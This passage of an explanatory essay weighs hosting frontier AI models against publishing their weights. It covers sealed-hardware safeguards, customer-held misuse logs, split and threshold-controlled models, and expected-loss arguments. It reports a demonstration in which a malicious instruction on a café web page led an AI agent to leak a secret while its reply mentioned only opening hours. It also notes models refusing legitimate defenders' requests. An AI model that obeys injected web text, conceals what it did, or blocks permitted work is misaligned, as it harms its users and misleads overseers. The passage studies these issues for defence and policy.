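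This design reduces mistakes more than it reduces the provider's discretion. The provider still decides which proofs to accept, and OpenMined writes only that the provider "could consider" an exception. A binding rule that customers with equal proof get equal treatment would make favouritism easier to detect, since a rejected customer could point to someone with the same credentials. The issuers could also exclude people. If only a national cyber agency could certify defenders, a government could shut out a critic by refusing a certificate, without contacting the provider.

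OpenMined wants to go further, with what it calls attribution-based control. Several organisations contribute data and models to an answer, and each controls its own contribution, instead of one company holding everything behind a single service. A hospital, for example, could let a model consult its records for one query and refuse the next. The user chooses which sources to trust. The system records which sources contributed, so an investigator can trace a harmful answer.

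This works best when the models remain separate. Software can route each request to one of them, or send it to several and combine the answers. If a developer merges the models' weights, it is much harder to tell what each contributed or to withdraw one. Routing makes a customer less dependent on any single provider, and many businesses already work this way. OpenMined cites a 2025 survey of 100 company technology chiefs, 37 per cent of whom used five or more models. But OpenMined acknowledges that a user could also route a dangerous request to the least restricted model in the pool. The owner of the best model could also still withhold it.

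OpenMined is testing attribution-based control and is looking for partners. It has not reported that any provider has used the system to grant an exception during an attack.

### Safeguards in sealed hardware

A provider normally has to read requests to screen them, and customers have to trust it not to use what it reads for anything else. Some processors can isolate a program so that even the machine's owner can't look inside while it runs. Engineers call this protected area a trusted execution environment. Safeguards can run there too:

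1. The chip loads the provider's software, including the model and its classifiers, into the sealed area and computes a fingerprint of the code.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for. This step is called remote attestation.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one for an approved version.
4. If they match, the user sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.
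5. The classifiers read the request there and block it or let it through. Only the answer and any permitted alerts come out.

The technology already works for ordinary requests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured its performance on central processors and graphics chips, and called it the only pragmatic way to protect language models while they run. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud offers a sealed service with a publicly checkable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Anthropic published its own technical approach in June 2025.

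On sealed hardware, the provider can't search customers' requests for their business plans or political views. It also can't secretly change the code for one customer, because the code's fingerprint would change. If Anthropic had run Fable 5 this way, an auditor who knew the approved code could have detected the hidden techniques that weakened some researchers' answers.

Cryptographic proofs could serve a similar purpose. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for checking the output of commercial APIs. The public information includes every model update, the version that handled each request, and a log of outages, each of which must apply uniformly to all customers in a declared group. This would make it harder for a provider to pass off a cutoff aimed at one customer as a technical fault.

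A fingerprint shows which code is running but not whether that code is fair. A classifier that flagged criticism of the provider would pass attestation just as one that flagged nerve gas would. Somebody has to read the code, but publishing a classifier helps attackers evade it. A trusted auditor could inspect it privately and then publish the approved fingerprint, but this brings back the problem of who checks the outside body. The auditor would also have to keep up with urgent updates, such as the classifier that Anthropic trained in June. The provider could install such a fix immediately if it logged the change publicly and submitted the code for review afterwards.

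### How much monitoring survives

A classifier that judges one request at a time works just as well in a sealed machine. Finding attacks spread over many requests is harder because it requires some record of the earlier ones. Stolen credentials are also hard to spot without a record of normal use.

Anthropic's answer is to keep the logs in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. It worked out this approach with more than 100 customers and announced it in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, planning a phased introduction during the autumn. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. This suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using its credentials. It would do little good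 if the customer were the attacker, as with the platform that served virology researchers at a military institute, because the alert would go to the people it was about. Vetting the customers who join is therefore essential, and Anthropic restricts the programme to eligible organisations.

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also sends OpenAI a limited alert so that it can act against a malicious customer. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the relevant material with OpenAI to appeal, so an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to prove its innocence. The system doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI also still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, because US law requires it to report them.

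Keeping employees away from the data protects it less than sealing it does. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written when OpenAI had only previewed its system, points out that software written by the provider still has to unlock the content to scan it. At that time, neither company had published its criteria for unsafe use or an independent audit of its design. OpenAI released a technical white paper on 22 September, but part of the problem remains. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system limits what each review can reveal, but that the total revealed over many reviews is still an open issue.

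Small alerts can reveal a lot when they are repeated. If each review returns one of 16 labels, it reveals at most 4 bits of information, so a thousand reviews could reveal up to 4,000 bits, or 500 characters of text. An honest provider's labels would reveal far less, since nearly all of them would mean "nothing found". But a provider that designed the labels to extract information could learn a good deal about a customer without any employee reading a prompt.

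Shiina and colleagues built CORDE, a system that records every disclosure of user data. The data stays in a sealed area by default. Before releasing any of it, the software writes the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log that the user can inspect, and it withholds the data if the log entry fails. A separate sealed service protects the log from alteration.

They demonstrated the system with an AI agent that had been told a secret. When the user later asked for a café's opening hours, a malicious instruction on the café's web page led the agent to send the secret to a stranger's address. The agent's reply mentioned only the opening hours, but the user found the secret in the log. A second agent then examined the conversation inside the sealed area, traced the leak to the web page and sent the provider a report that left the secret out. So a sealed conversation can still be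 investigated, at least when the user asks.

Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks with and without the log, using an agent that made repeated calls to outside services. The log raised the average time by only 0.44 per cent, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 outgoing requests matched an entry in the log.

This openness makes misuse harder to prevent. A would-be poisoner could read the log and learn which conversation had alerted the provider, and why. The provider could hide such entries for a few weeks, but then users could no longer be sure that the log was complete. CORDE also follows each user's data separately, and its designers did not consider combining data from several users, so the distillation campaign that Alibaba spread over thousands of accounts would be very hard to detect. It might be possible to compare accounts inside the sealed area, but the provider would need to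 know which customers to stop, and telling it would itself be a disclosure.

Sealing also moves trust to the makers of the hardware. CORDE ran on AMD processors and an Nvidia graphics chip in Microsoft's cloud. Users have to trust the chips to protect secrets and sign accurate fingerprints, and Shiina and colleagues excluded attacks that infer data from side effects such as timing. All three companies are American, so the US government has authority over every layer. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges.

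Sealed hardware does almost nothing to prevent access from being revoked. A provider that can't read a customer's requests can still close the account, and a government can still order it to. Attestation would not have preserved access for the foreign nationals who lost Fable 5 in June.

### Splitting the model

To take revocation away from a single company, several parties would have to share control of the model itself. Cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data, or for computing jointly without revealing each party's inputs, were far too slow for training large neural networks when *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic et al., 2018) was published. The paper instead proposes giving each party a different part of the network, so that nobody could run it without the others. Someone with one part might still retrain the missing ones, so the protection depends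 on how much computing that would take.

An attacker might also collect the parts one at a time. This is a danger in a network of volunteers, where a participant can leave and rejoin under new names until it has held every part. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) address this by continually changing the parts so that parts from different times don't fit together.

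In a toy model that multiplies its input by 15, one participant's part multiplies by 3 and the next participant's multiplies the result by 5. The participants agree on a random number, say 2. One multiplies its part by 2 and gets 6, the other divides its part by 2 and gets 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 15. They then forget the number. Next time they choose 4, which changes the parts to 24 and 0.625, and the model still multiplies by 15. An attacker who combines the old 6 with the new 0.625 gets a useless 3.75 instead of 15.

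In a real model, the participants use large random matrices instead of single numbers. For the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, each matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, so an attacker can't guess the correction. Long and colleagues found that:

- changing the parts every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3 per cent and used about 10 per cent more graphics memory;
- after 10,000 changes, the model's performance was essentially the same, provided the participants kept a high-precision copy of their parts;
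- an attacker who had mismatched versions of every part still needed at least 60 per cent of the computing used to train the model from scratch.

If that last figure held for a model that cost $100 million to train, stealing it this way would cost about $60 million. But Long and colleagues simulated everything with small models on one machine, and assumed that most participants were honest. Other groups have run split models over the internet without this protection. One such system produced about six tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model, which is slow for a chatbot.

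No participant could copy the model or run it alone, which removes a great deal of discretion but may also remove the means of preventing misuse. Long and colleagues warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which could help people who want to host harmful AI without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants should jointly monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, but they didn't build this. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, also raises this danger. It proposes allocating the right to use the model in proportion to the computing each participant contributed during training. Companies with the most chips would have the largest share, so a few companies might still dominate a model that no one could steal.

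### Three keys out of five

A handful of known institutions could share control without distributing the model's computation over the internet. Suppose a provider, a university, a consumer group, a standards body and a court-appointed trustee each hold a digital key. The servers run in sealed hardware and permanently cut off a customer only if at least three of the five sign the order. Unlocking the weights could also require at least three keyholders. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a secret key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, while two reveal nothing. The sealed machine would do the rebuilding, so no keyholder would see the whole key.

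Whether three is the right number depends on how often keyholders make mistakes. Assume that each one independently backs a wrongful cutoff 10 per cent of the time and a rightful one 90 per cent of the time. Three or more of the five back a wrongful cutoff with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.9 per cent.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five agree. The same calculation for other rules gives:

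| Signatures required | Wrongful cutoffs that pass | Rightful cutoffs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 10% | 90% |
| 1 of 5 | 41.0% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% |

Requiring three of five parties to agree on a ban leads to fewer wrongful bans than a single decision-maker and misses fewer people who deserve one, so in this case dispersing power also improves misuse prevention. Requiring all five to agree prevents almost all wrongful bans but lets 41 per cent of the people who deserve a ban keep their access. Simply splitting a model into five parts has the same defect, because any holder can veto any request.

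The main drawback is that three institutions might take days to examine a case. A provider could keep the power to suspend an account immediately, but the suspension would lapse after, say, 72 hours unless three keyholders confirmed it. The rules would have to forbid the provider from renewing the suspension without new evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the keyholders make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same summary written by the provider, a misleading summary could lead them all to the same mistake, and requiring five signatures would be little safer than requiring one. They would need separate access to the evidence, which conflicts with keeping customers' requests private. A report prepared inside the sealed area, as in CORDE, might give them the facts without exposing the whole conversation.

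Software for some of this exists. The program CORDE uses for its log can recover from a disaster using shares of a key, though CORDE doesn't use that feature. Persuading a provider to give up the final say is harder, and no leading provider has announced such an arrangement.

### When one government can compel every keyholder

Five keyholders in the same country answer to the same government. If that government can legally order all five to sign, it can cut a customer off by itself. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, wrongful cutoffs go through about 12 times as often as they would with independent keyholders who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time.

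The government doesn't have to compel all five keyholders. The next table assumes it orders some of them to back a wrongful cutoff, or to block a rightful one, perhaps because the customer is one of its own hackers. The others decide independently, as before.

| Keyholders under orders | Wrongful cutoffs that pass | Rightful cutoffs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 94.8% |
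| 2 | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| 3 or more | 100% | 0% |

If two keyholders are under orders, a wrongful cutoff passes whenever any of the other three makes a mistake, which happens 27.1 per cent of the time. That is worse than leaving the decision to a single independent party.

Putting each keyholder in a different country would help, as long as no government could compel more than one. But the keys control only what the software does. A government could still order the data centre to disconnect a customer or cut the power, and the keyholders could not prevent it. Protecting against this would require running copies of the model in several countries, which would create more places where someone could steal the weights.

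It would also require governments to accept a foreign veto over a model they consider a security risk. In September, the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models even from British government testers. OpenMined cites reports that American pressure on hosted models is pushing some developers towards open weights, because nobody can order a provider to switch those off.

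## When does one danger outweigh the other?

Hosting a model instead of publishing its weights reduces the danger of misuse but increases the danger of concentrated power. For someone who worries about both, the choice depends on how large each change is.

### Two expected losses

A common way to compare uncertain harms is by expected loss, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. If a disaster that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. Hosting changes only part of such a loss, and only for a time, so each change is the product of four numbers:

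chance of the harm per year × size of the harm × share that hosting changes × years for which it does

Hosting is the better choice if the misuse it prevents, calculated this way, exceeds the loss from concentrated power that it adds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model could help somebody start an epidemic. If the developer publishes the weights, there is a 1.5 per cent chance each year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Hosting the model instead removes only 40 per cent of that risk, because some attackers would get past the safeguards or find help elsewhere. After six months, a rival publishes an equally capable model, and hosting no longer makes a difference. Hosting therefore prevents 0.015 × 100,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 300 expected deaths.

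Suppose also that hosting carries a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that somebody uses control of AI to take over a government, a harm as bad as a million deaths. Publishing would remove only a tenth of that risk, because the company would keep its chips, its staff and its next model. If this effect also lasts six months, hosting adds 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 expected deaths or their equivalent, and is the better choice by six to one. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

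| Change to the example | Misuse loss prevented | Power loss added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 50 | Hosting |
| The rival publishes after one month, which ends both effects | 50 | 8 | Hosting |
| Publishing would remove half of the power risk | 300 | 250 | Hosting |
| The yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.2 per cent | 40 | 50 | Publishing |
| The effect on power lasts five years | 300 | 500 | Publishing |
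| The takeover is as bad as 100 million deaths | 300 | 5,000 | Publishing |

A shorter capability gap makes the choice matter less. It can change which option is better only if concentrated power outlasts the gap, for instance because the company used its lead to tie customers to its service.

The size of the harm from concentrated power is the easiest input to get wrong by a large factor. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or worldwide authoritarian rule that nobody can remove. But they acknowledge that such rule might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million. That difference is a factor of 100,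 and a factor of six is enough to reverse the example's conclusion.

The experts considered the two dangers about equally likely. On average, those who rated each risk gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the centralisation of power 18.0 per cent, or about 4.6 and 3.9 per cent a year. With cost-effective precautions, the five-year figures fell to 12 and 11 per cent. These are opinions, not measured frequencies, and the categories are broad. The weapons category includes autonomous weapons that states build for themselves, which a decision to host a chatbot would hardly affect.

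The 1.5 per cent in the example resembles a real forecast. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing a randomised trial of how much language models improve laboratory skills. They also thought that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. A model's usefulness in the laboratory therefore can't be used as a measure of the yearly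 chance of an attack.

### Whom hosting delays

Hosting protects people only from attackers who can't get a similar model another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. Skilled adversaries may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Defenders with little money often can't do any of this.

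In Commey's illustrative figures, skilled adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. If each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, 39 per cent of the skilled adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders still lack one after a year. Publishing the weights would help only those without a substitute, so it would help defenders more than skilled adversaries. But an opportunist who would never have found a substitute gets the full benefit of the model. Publishing can help skilled adversaries more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

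Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with default safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3 per cent, permanent hosting in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8 per cent. Permanent hosting was best in 38.2 per cent of the combinations in the most severe quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 2.5 per cent of those in the least severe quarter.

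The percentages depend on ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised hosting's share to 32.3 per cent, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7 per cent. The success of default safeguards also depends on Commey's baseline assumption that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse even though experts can remove them. That seems optimistic once somebody has posted an unprotected copy.

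The exercise is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The ranking depended at least as much on the wider benefits of openness, and on the lasting losses that could follow if a politician captured a hosted system or an attacker broke into it, as on the speed of the adversaries.

### Keeping the option to publish

A developer can publish a hosted model later but can't recall a published one, which Zhang calls the "irreversibility dilemma". Hosting therefore has what economists would call option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

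Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a year of hosting it would reveal whether it is. In invented units, publishing a harmless model today is worth 50 to society, publishing it in a year is worth 40, and publishing a dangerous one is worth −200. Publishing today is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25 on average. Waiting a year, and then publishing only if the model is harmless, is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, so waiting is better even though the model is probably harmless.

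But this assumes that the developer will publish a harmless model when the year is over. If there is only a 60 per cent chance of that, waiting is worth 0.6 × 36 = 21.6, and publishing today is better. In this example, waiting makes sense only if the developer is at least 69 per cent likely to publish it.

Developers have a mixed record on publishing model weights. OpenAI took 264 days after announcing the largest version of GPT-2 to publish it, while Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3. Anthropic has never published a model's weights. Commey points out that a company that hosts a model keeps the subscription revenue, user data and users' dependence whether or not the restriction protects anyone, so it may want to restrict access for longer than society would. A company can also publish too readily, for example to undercut a competitor's product while other people suffer the harm from misuse.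 Özcan and colleagues want developers to tie publication to concrete, testable safety criteria, which would make a promise to publish easier to check.

Delaying a release is less useful when rivals release their own models, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the small risks each release adds can compound. If ten releases each raised the risk by 10 per cent, they would multiply it by about 2.6, and nobody could undo any of the releases.

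The main reply to the option-value argument is that power can be hard to take back too. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the concentration of power through AI infrastructure will be nearly impossible to reverse once established, because the leaders' advantages in data and computing reinforce themselves. A government used to approving lists of customers may not give that up either. A fair comparison has to count irreversible losses on both sides. Commey's baseline assumes a lasting loss from publication but none from hosting, which favours hosting from the start. When Commey varied the lasting loss from hosting, hosting came out best in 25.8 per cent of the combinations where the loss was smallest and 12.7 per cent where it was largest.

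The argument for publishing a model to prevent entrenched power is persuasive when the model would give its owner a decisive lead, but much less so when rivals will match it in three months. Courts, voters and competitors sometimes break up concentrated power, whereas copies of a published model never expire. The argument also works only if publishing would prevent the entrenchment. If a company's power comes from its chips, giving away last year's model may hardly reduce it.

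### The case for strict control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to accept much more concentrated power than any AI company has today. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

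Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Severe punishment would not have saved cities. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The police would have to stop every one of them beforehand.

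Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited means to prevent crime and cooperate with one another, and some people want to do terrible things. Protection against every technology that could cause such devastation would require surveillance of nearly everyone and strong global governance. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks that being confident it is false would be unreasonable.

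One of Bostrom's smaller proposals is much like hosted access. Society could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA as a service instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. Bostrom also argues against waiting for clear evidence of danger before building controls, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before the attack.

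Bostrom acknowledges that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He leaves open whether the danger justifies the remedy. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also doubts that unlikely extreme cases are a good guide to policy. Cheap exploits from open-weight models are evidence that ability is spreading, but they don't show that damage is rising with it.

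In the expected-loss comparison, Bostrom makes a strong case that the harm could be enormous, but doesn't estimate its probability. His argument also supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. It would justify blocking help with causing a pandemic, but not Anthropic's restrictions on research that might produce a competitor.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want control over fewer things. Their policy of nonproliferation would keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and small rogue states, much as treaties do with nuclear material. They decide which technologies to restrict in two steps:

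1. Ask whether wide access would help defenders more than attackers. If it would, spread the technology widely.
2. If it would help attackers more, ask whether the harm could be catastrophic. If it could, restrict access. If the harm would stay local, the answer is debatable.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure call for restriction. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists, because the weights would be "irreversibly proliferated" once released. Approved scientists could still use the models through a provider that checks who they are. Governments would also track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium.

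They reject a government project to monopolise advanced AI because rivals would probably sabotage it. They also think it implausible to protect model weights from a superpower's spies without crippling the company. Their plan would divide power among the strongest states, but ordinary people and smaller countries would still depend on those states, and on the companies they supervise, for the most dangerous abilities.

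Enforcement is the weak point. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the close link between an AI system's ability and the computing power that went into it. But matching an existing ability gets cheaper every year, so inspectors would have to watch more and more computers. Toner therefore considers adapting to AI's spread a "less authoritarian" strategy. A ban on open virology models would also have to bind China, whose companies publish the best open weights. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on controlling nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, and that no government gains from arming terrorists.

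### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think that nonproliferation would restrict freedom too much while doing too little to delay the spread of AI. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public. In their view, the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can get.

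To keep an AI ability from spreading for longer, a government would have to keep adding controls. Chip export rules would not be enough, so it would need to restrict open weights, then API access to capable models, and then license new releases. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop. Each new digital technology could bring a demand for further powers, whereas a successful nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

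They point to encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict for fear it would help criminals. Officials imposed export controls, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

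Kapoor and Narayanan would spend the effort on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They propose paying experts to report flaws in software that schools, hospitals and power grids use, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They add that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could leave an unprepared society exposed.

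Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, which is one reason politicians find restrictions tempting. Publishing dangerous weights on the assumption that hospitals will get help is therefore risky. Their argument is also mainly about government compulsion, and a developer can choose to keep its own model hosted without a licensing regime. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

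The Stimson Center argued in June 2026 that restricting access to models was also taking attention and money from fixing security flaws. As officials tightened restrictions on models such as Mythos, the Trump administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks. The Center expected an open model to match Mythos's abilities within a year, and GLM-5.3 came close by September. The Center wanted governments to speed up patching and support open models, which outside developers can examine and improve.

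The forecast was right, but the claim about diverted money is weaker. The Stimson Center gives no evidence that money spent on access controls would otherwise have gone to repairs. Anthropic paid for its own classifiers, and in Project Glasswing it combined restriction with repair. The proposed cut would be a mistake under any access policy. The comparison with open-source software also has limits, since a volunteer can find a bug by reading code but can't read billions of weights that way.

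### Hacking and biology

The answer can differ between two abilities of the same model:

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Can defenders use the same ability? | Yes, because finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it | Partly, because knowing how a pathogen works doesn't make a vaccine |
| How long does protection take? | Days or weeks for a browser, sometimes decades for infrastructure | Often years, and many viruses still have no cure |
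| What else does an attacker need? | A computer and a target | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| How does the harm spread? | Through systems with the same flaw | From person to person, without further effort |

One of Commey's formulas gives the chance that defenders finish before attackers. If both finish at random times with constant rates, that chance is the attackers' average time divided by the sum of the two averages. Suppose attackers take 6 months on average to get an equivalent model. A browser maker that takes 1 month on average to protect its users then has an 86 per cent chance of finishing first. A power company that takes 24 months has a 20 per cent chance, and the makers of a vaccine that takes 36 months have a 14 per cent chance.

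The power company's position is therefore closer to the vaccine maker's than to the browser maker's, though the power company and the browser maker both face hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that some infrastructure is hard to update because it has to run without interruption, relies on software whose maker has gone out of business, or works only with an old version. Chrome, by contrast, updates frequently.

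A few months of hosting can give a browser maker enough time to prepare, and after that there is little reason to keep the ability from the public. The same delay is too short for vaccine makers to catch up. It is still worth having because it avoids some months of risk, but the protection ends when a comparable open model appears. In biology, society needs either a lasting restriction, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, or defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker with perfect instructions still has to get the ingredients.

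Hosting can increase the harm from hacking. If publishing a model would let attackers do 100 units of damage and let defenders prevent 120, refusing to publish it would increase net harm by 20 units. Defenders use these tools every day, so models that refuse their requests hinder their work, as Hugging Face found when it tried to investigate a break-in. Refusals also hinder vaccine researchers, but biology has far fewer people to vet.

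Hacking and biology also differ in their effect on power. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists hacking among the abilities that could help a small group seize a state, so sole control of the best hacking model is dangerous in itself. A virus that nobody can steer is a poor tool for governing a country. The case for hosting a model instead of publishing it is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking, and there is less to fear from whoever hosts it. A developer might treat the two dangers differently within one model by filtering dangerous biology out of its training data before publishing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of filtering.

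### Facts in dispute

These writers disagree partly about values, such as how much surveillance is worth accepting to prevent a disaster. But several of their disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Hanson about how many people would attack if they could. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult wanted to kill many more but had limited expertise. A model that supplies expertise is very dangerous if there are many such groups, but Hanson's scepticism is justified if there are hardly any.

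They also disagree about how long hosting delays attackers. AISI found that open models reached the same hacking scores as closed ones four to seven months later. Commey points out that this gap doesn't measure how long either a criminal or a small hospital takes to obtain a model and put it to use.

Another gap in the evidence is how quickly software flaws get fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about cybersecurity depends on defenders turning access into working protection, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that infrastructure operators can. When the White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, it announced that teams had begun sorting reports of software flaws, but gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were being fixed. Providers could also publish how often their safeguards block legitimate defenders and how long it takes to grant an exception. Commey lists both among the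 quantities nobody has measured.

The hardest fact to establish is how much publishing a model reduces the power of the company that made it. If publishing reduces that power by a tenth, as in the invented example, hosting is often the better choice, but the Stimson Center's fears about a few companies and agencies matter much more if it removes nearly all of it. Commey's list of six missing measurements doesn't include this one. Commey's model includes surveillance, unfair refusals and political capture only as unmeasured parts of broader terms, whose values Commey assumed.
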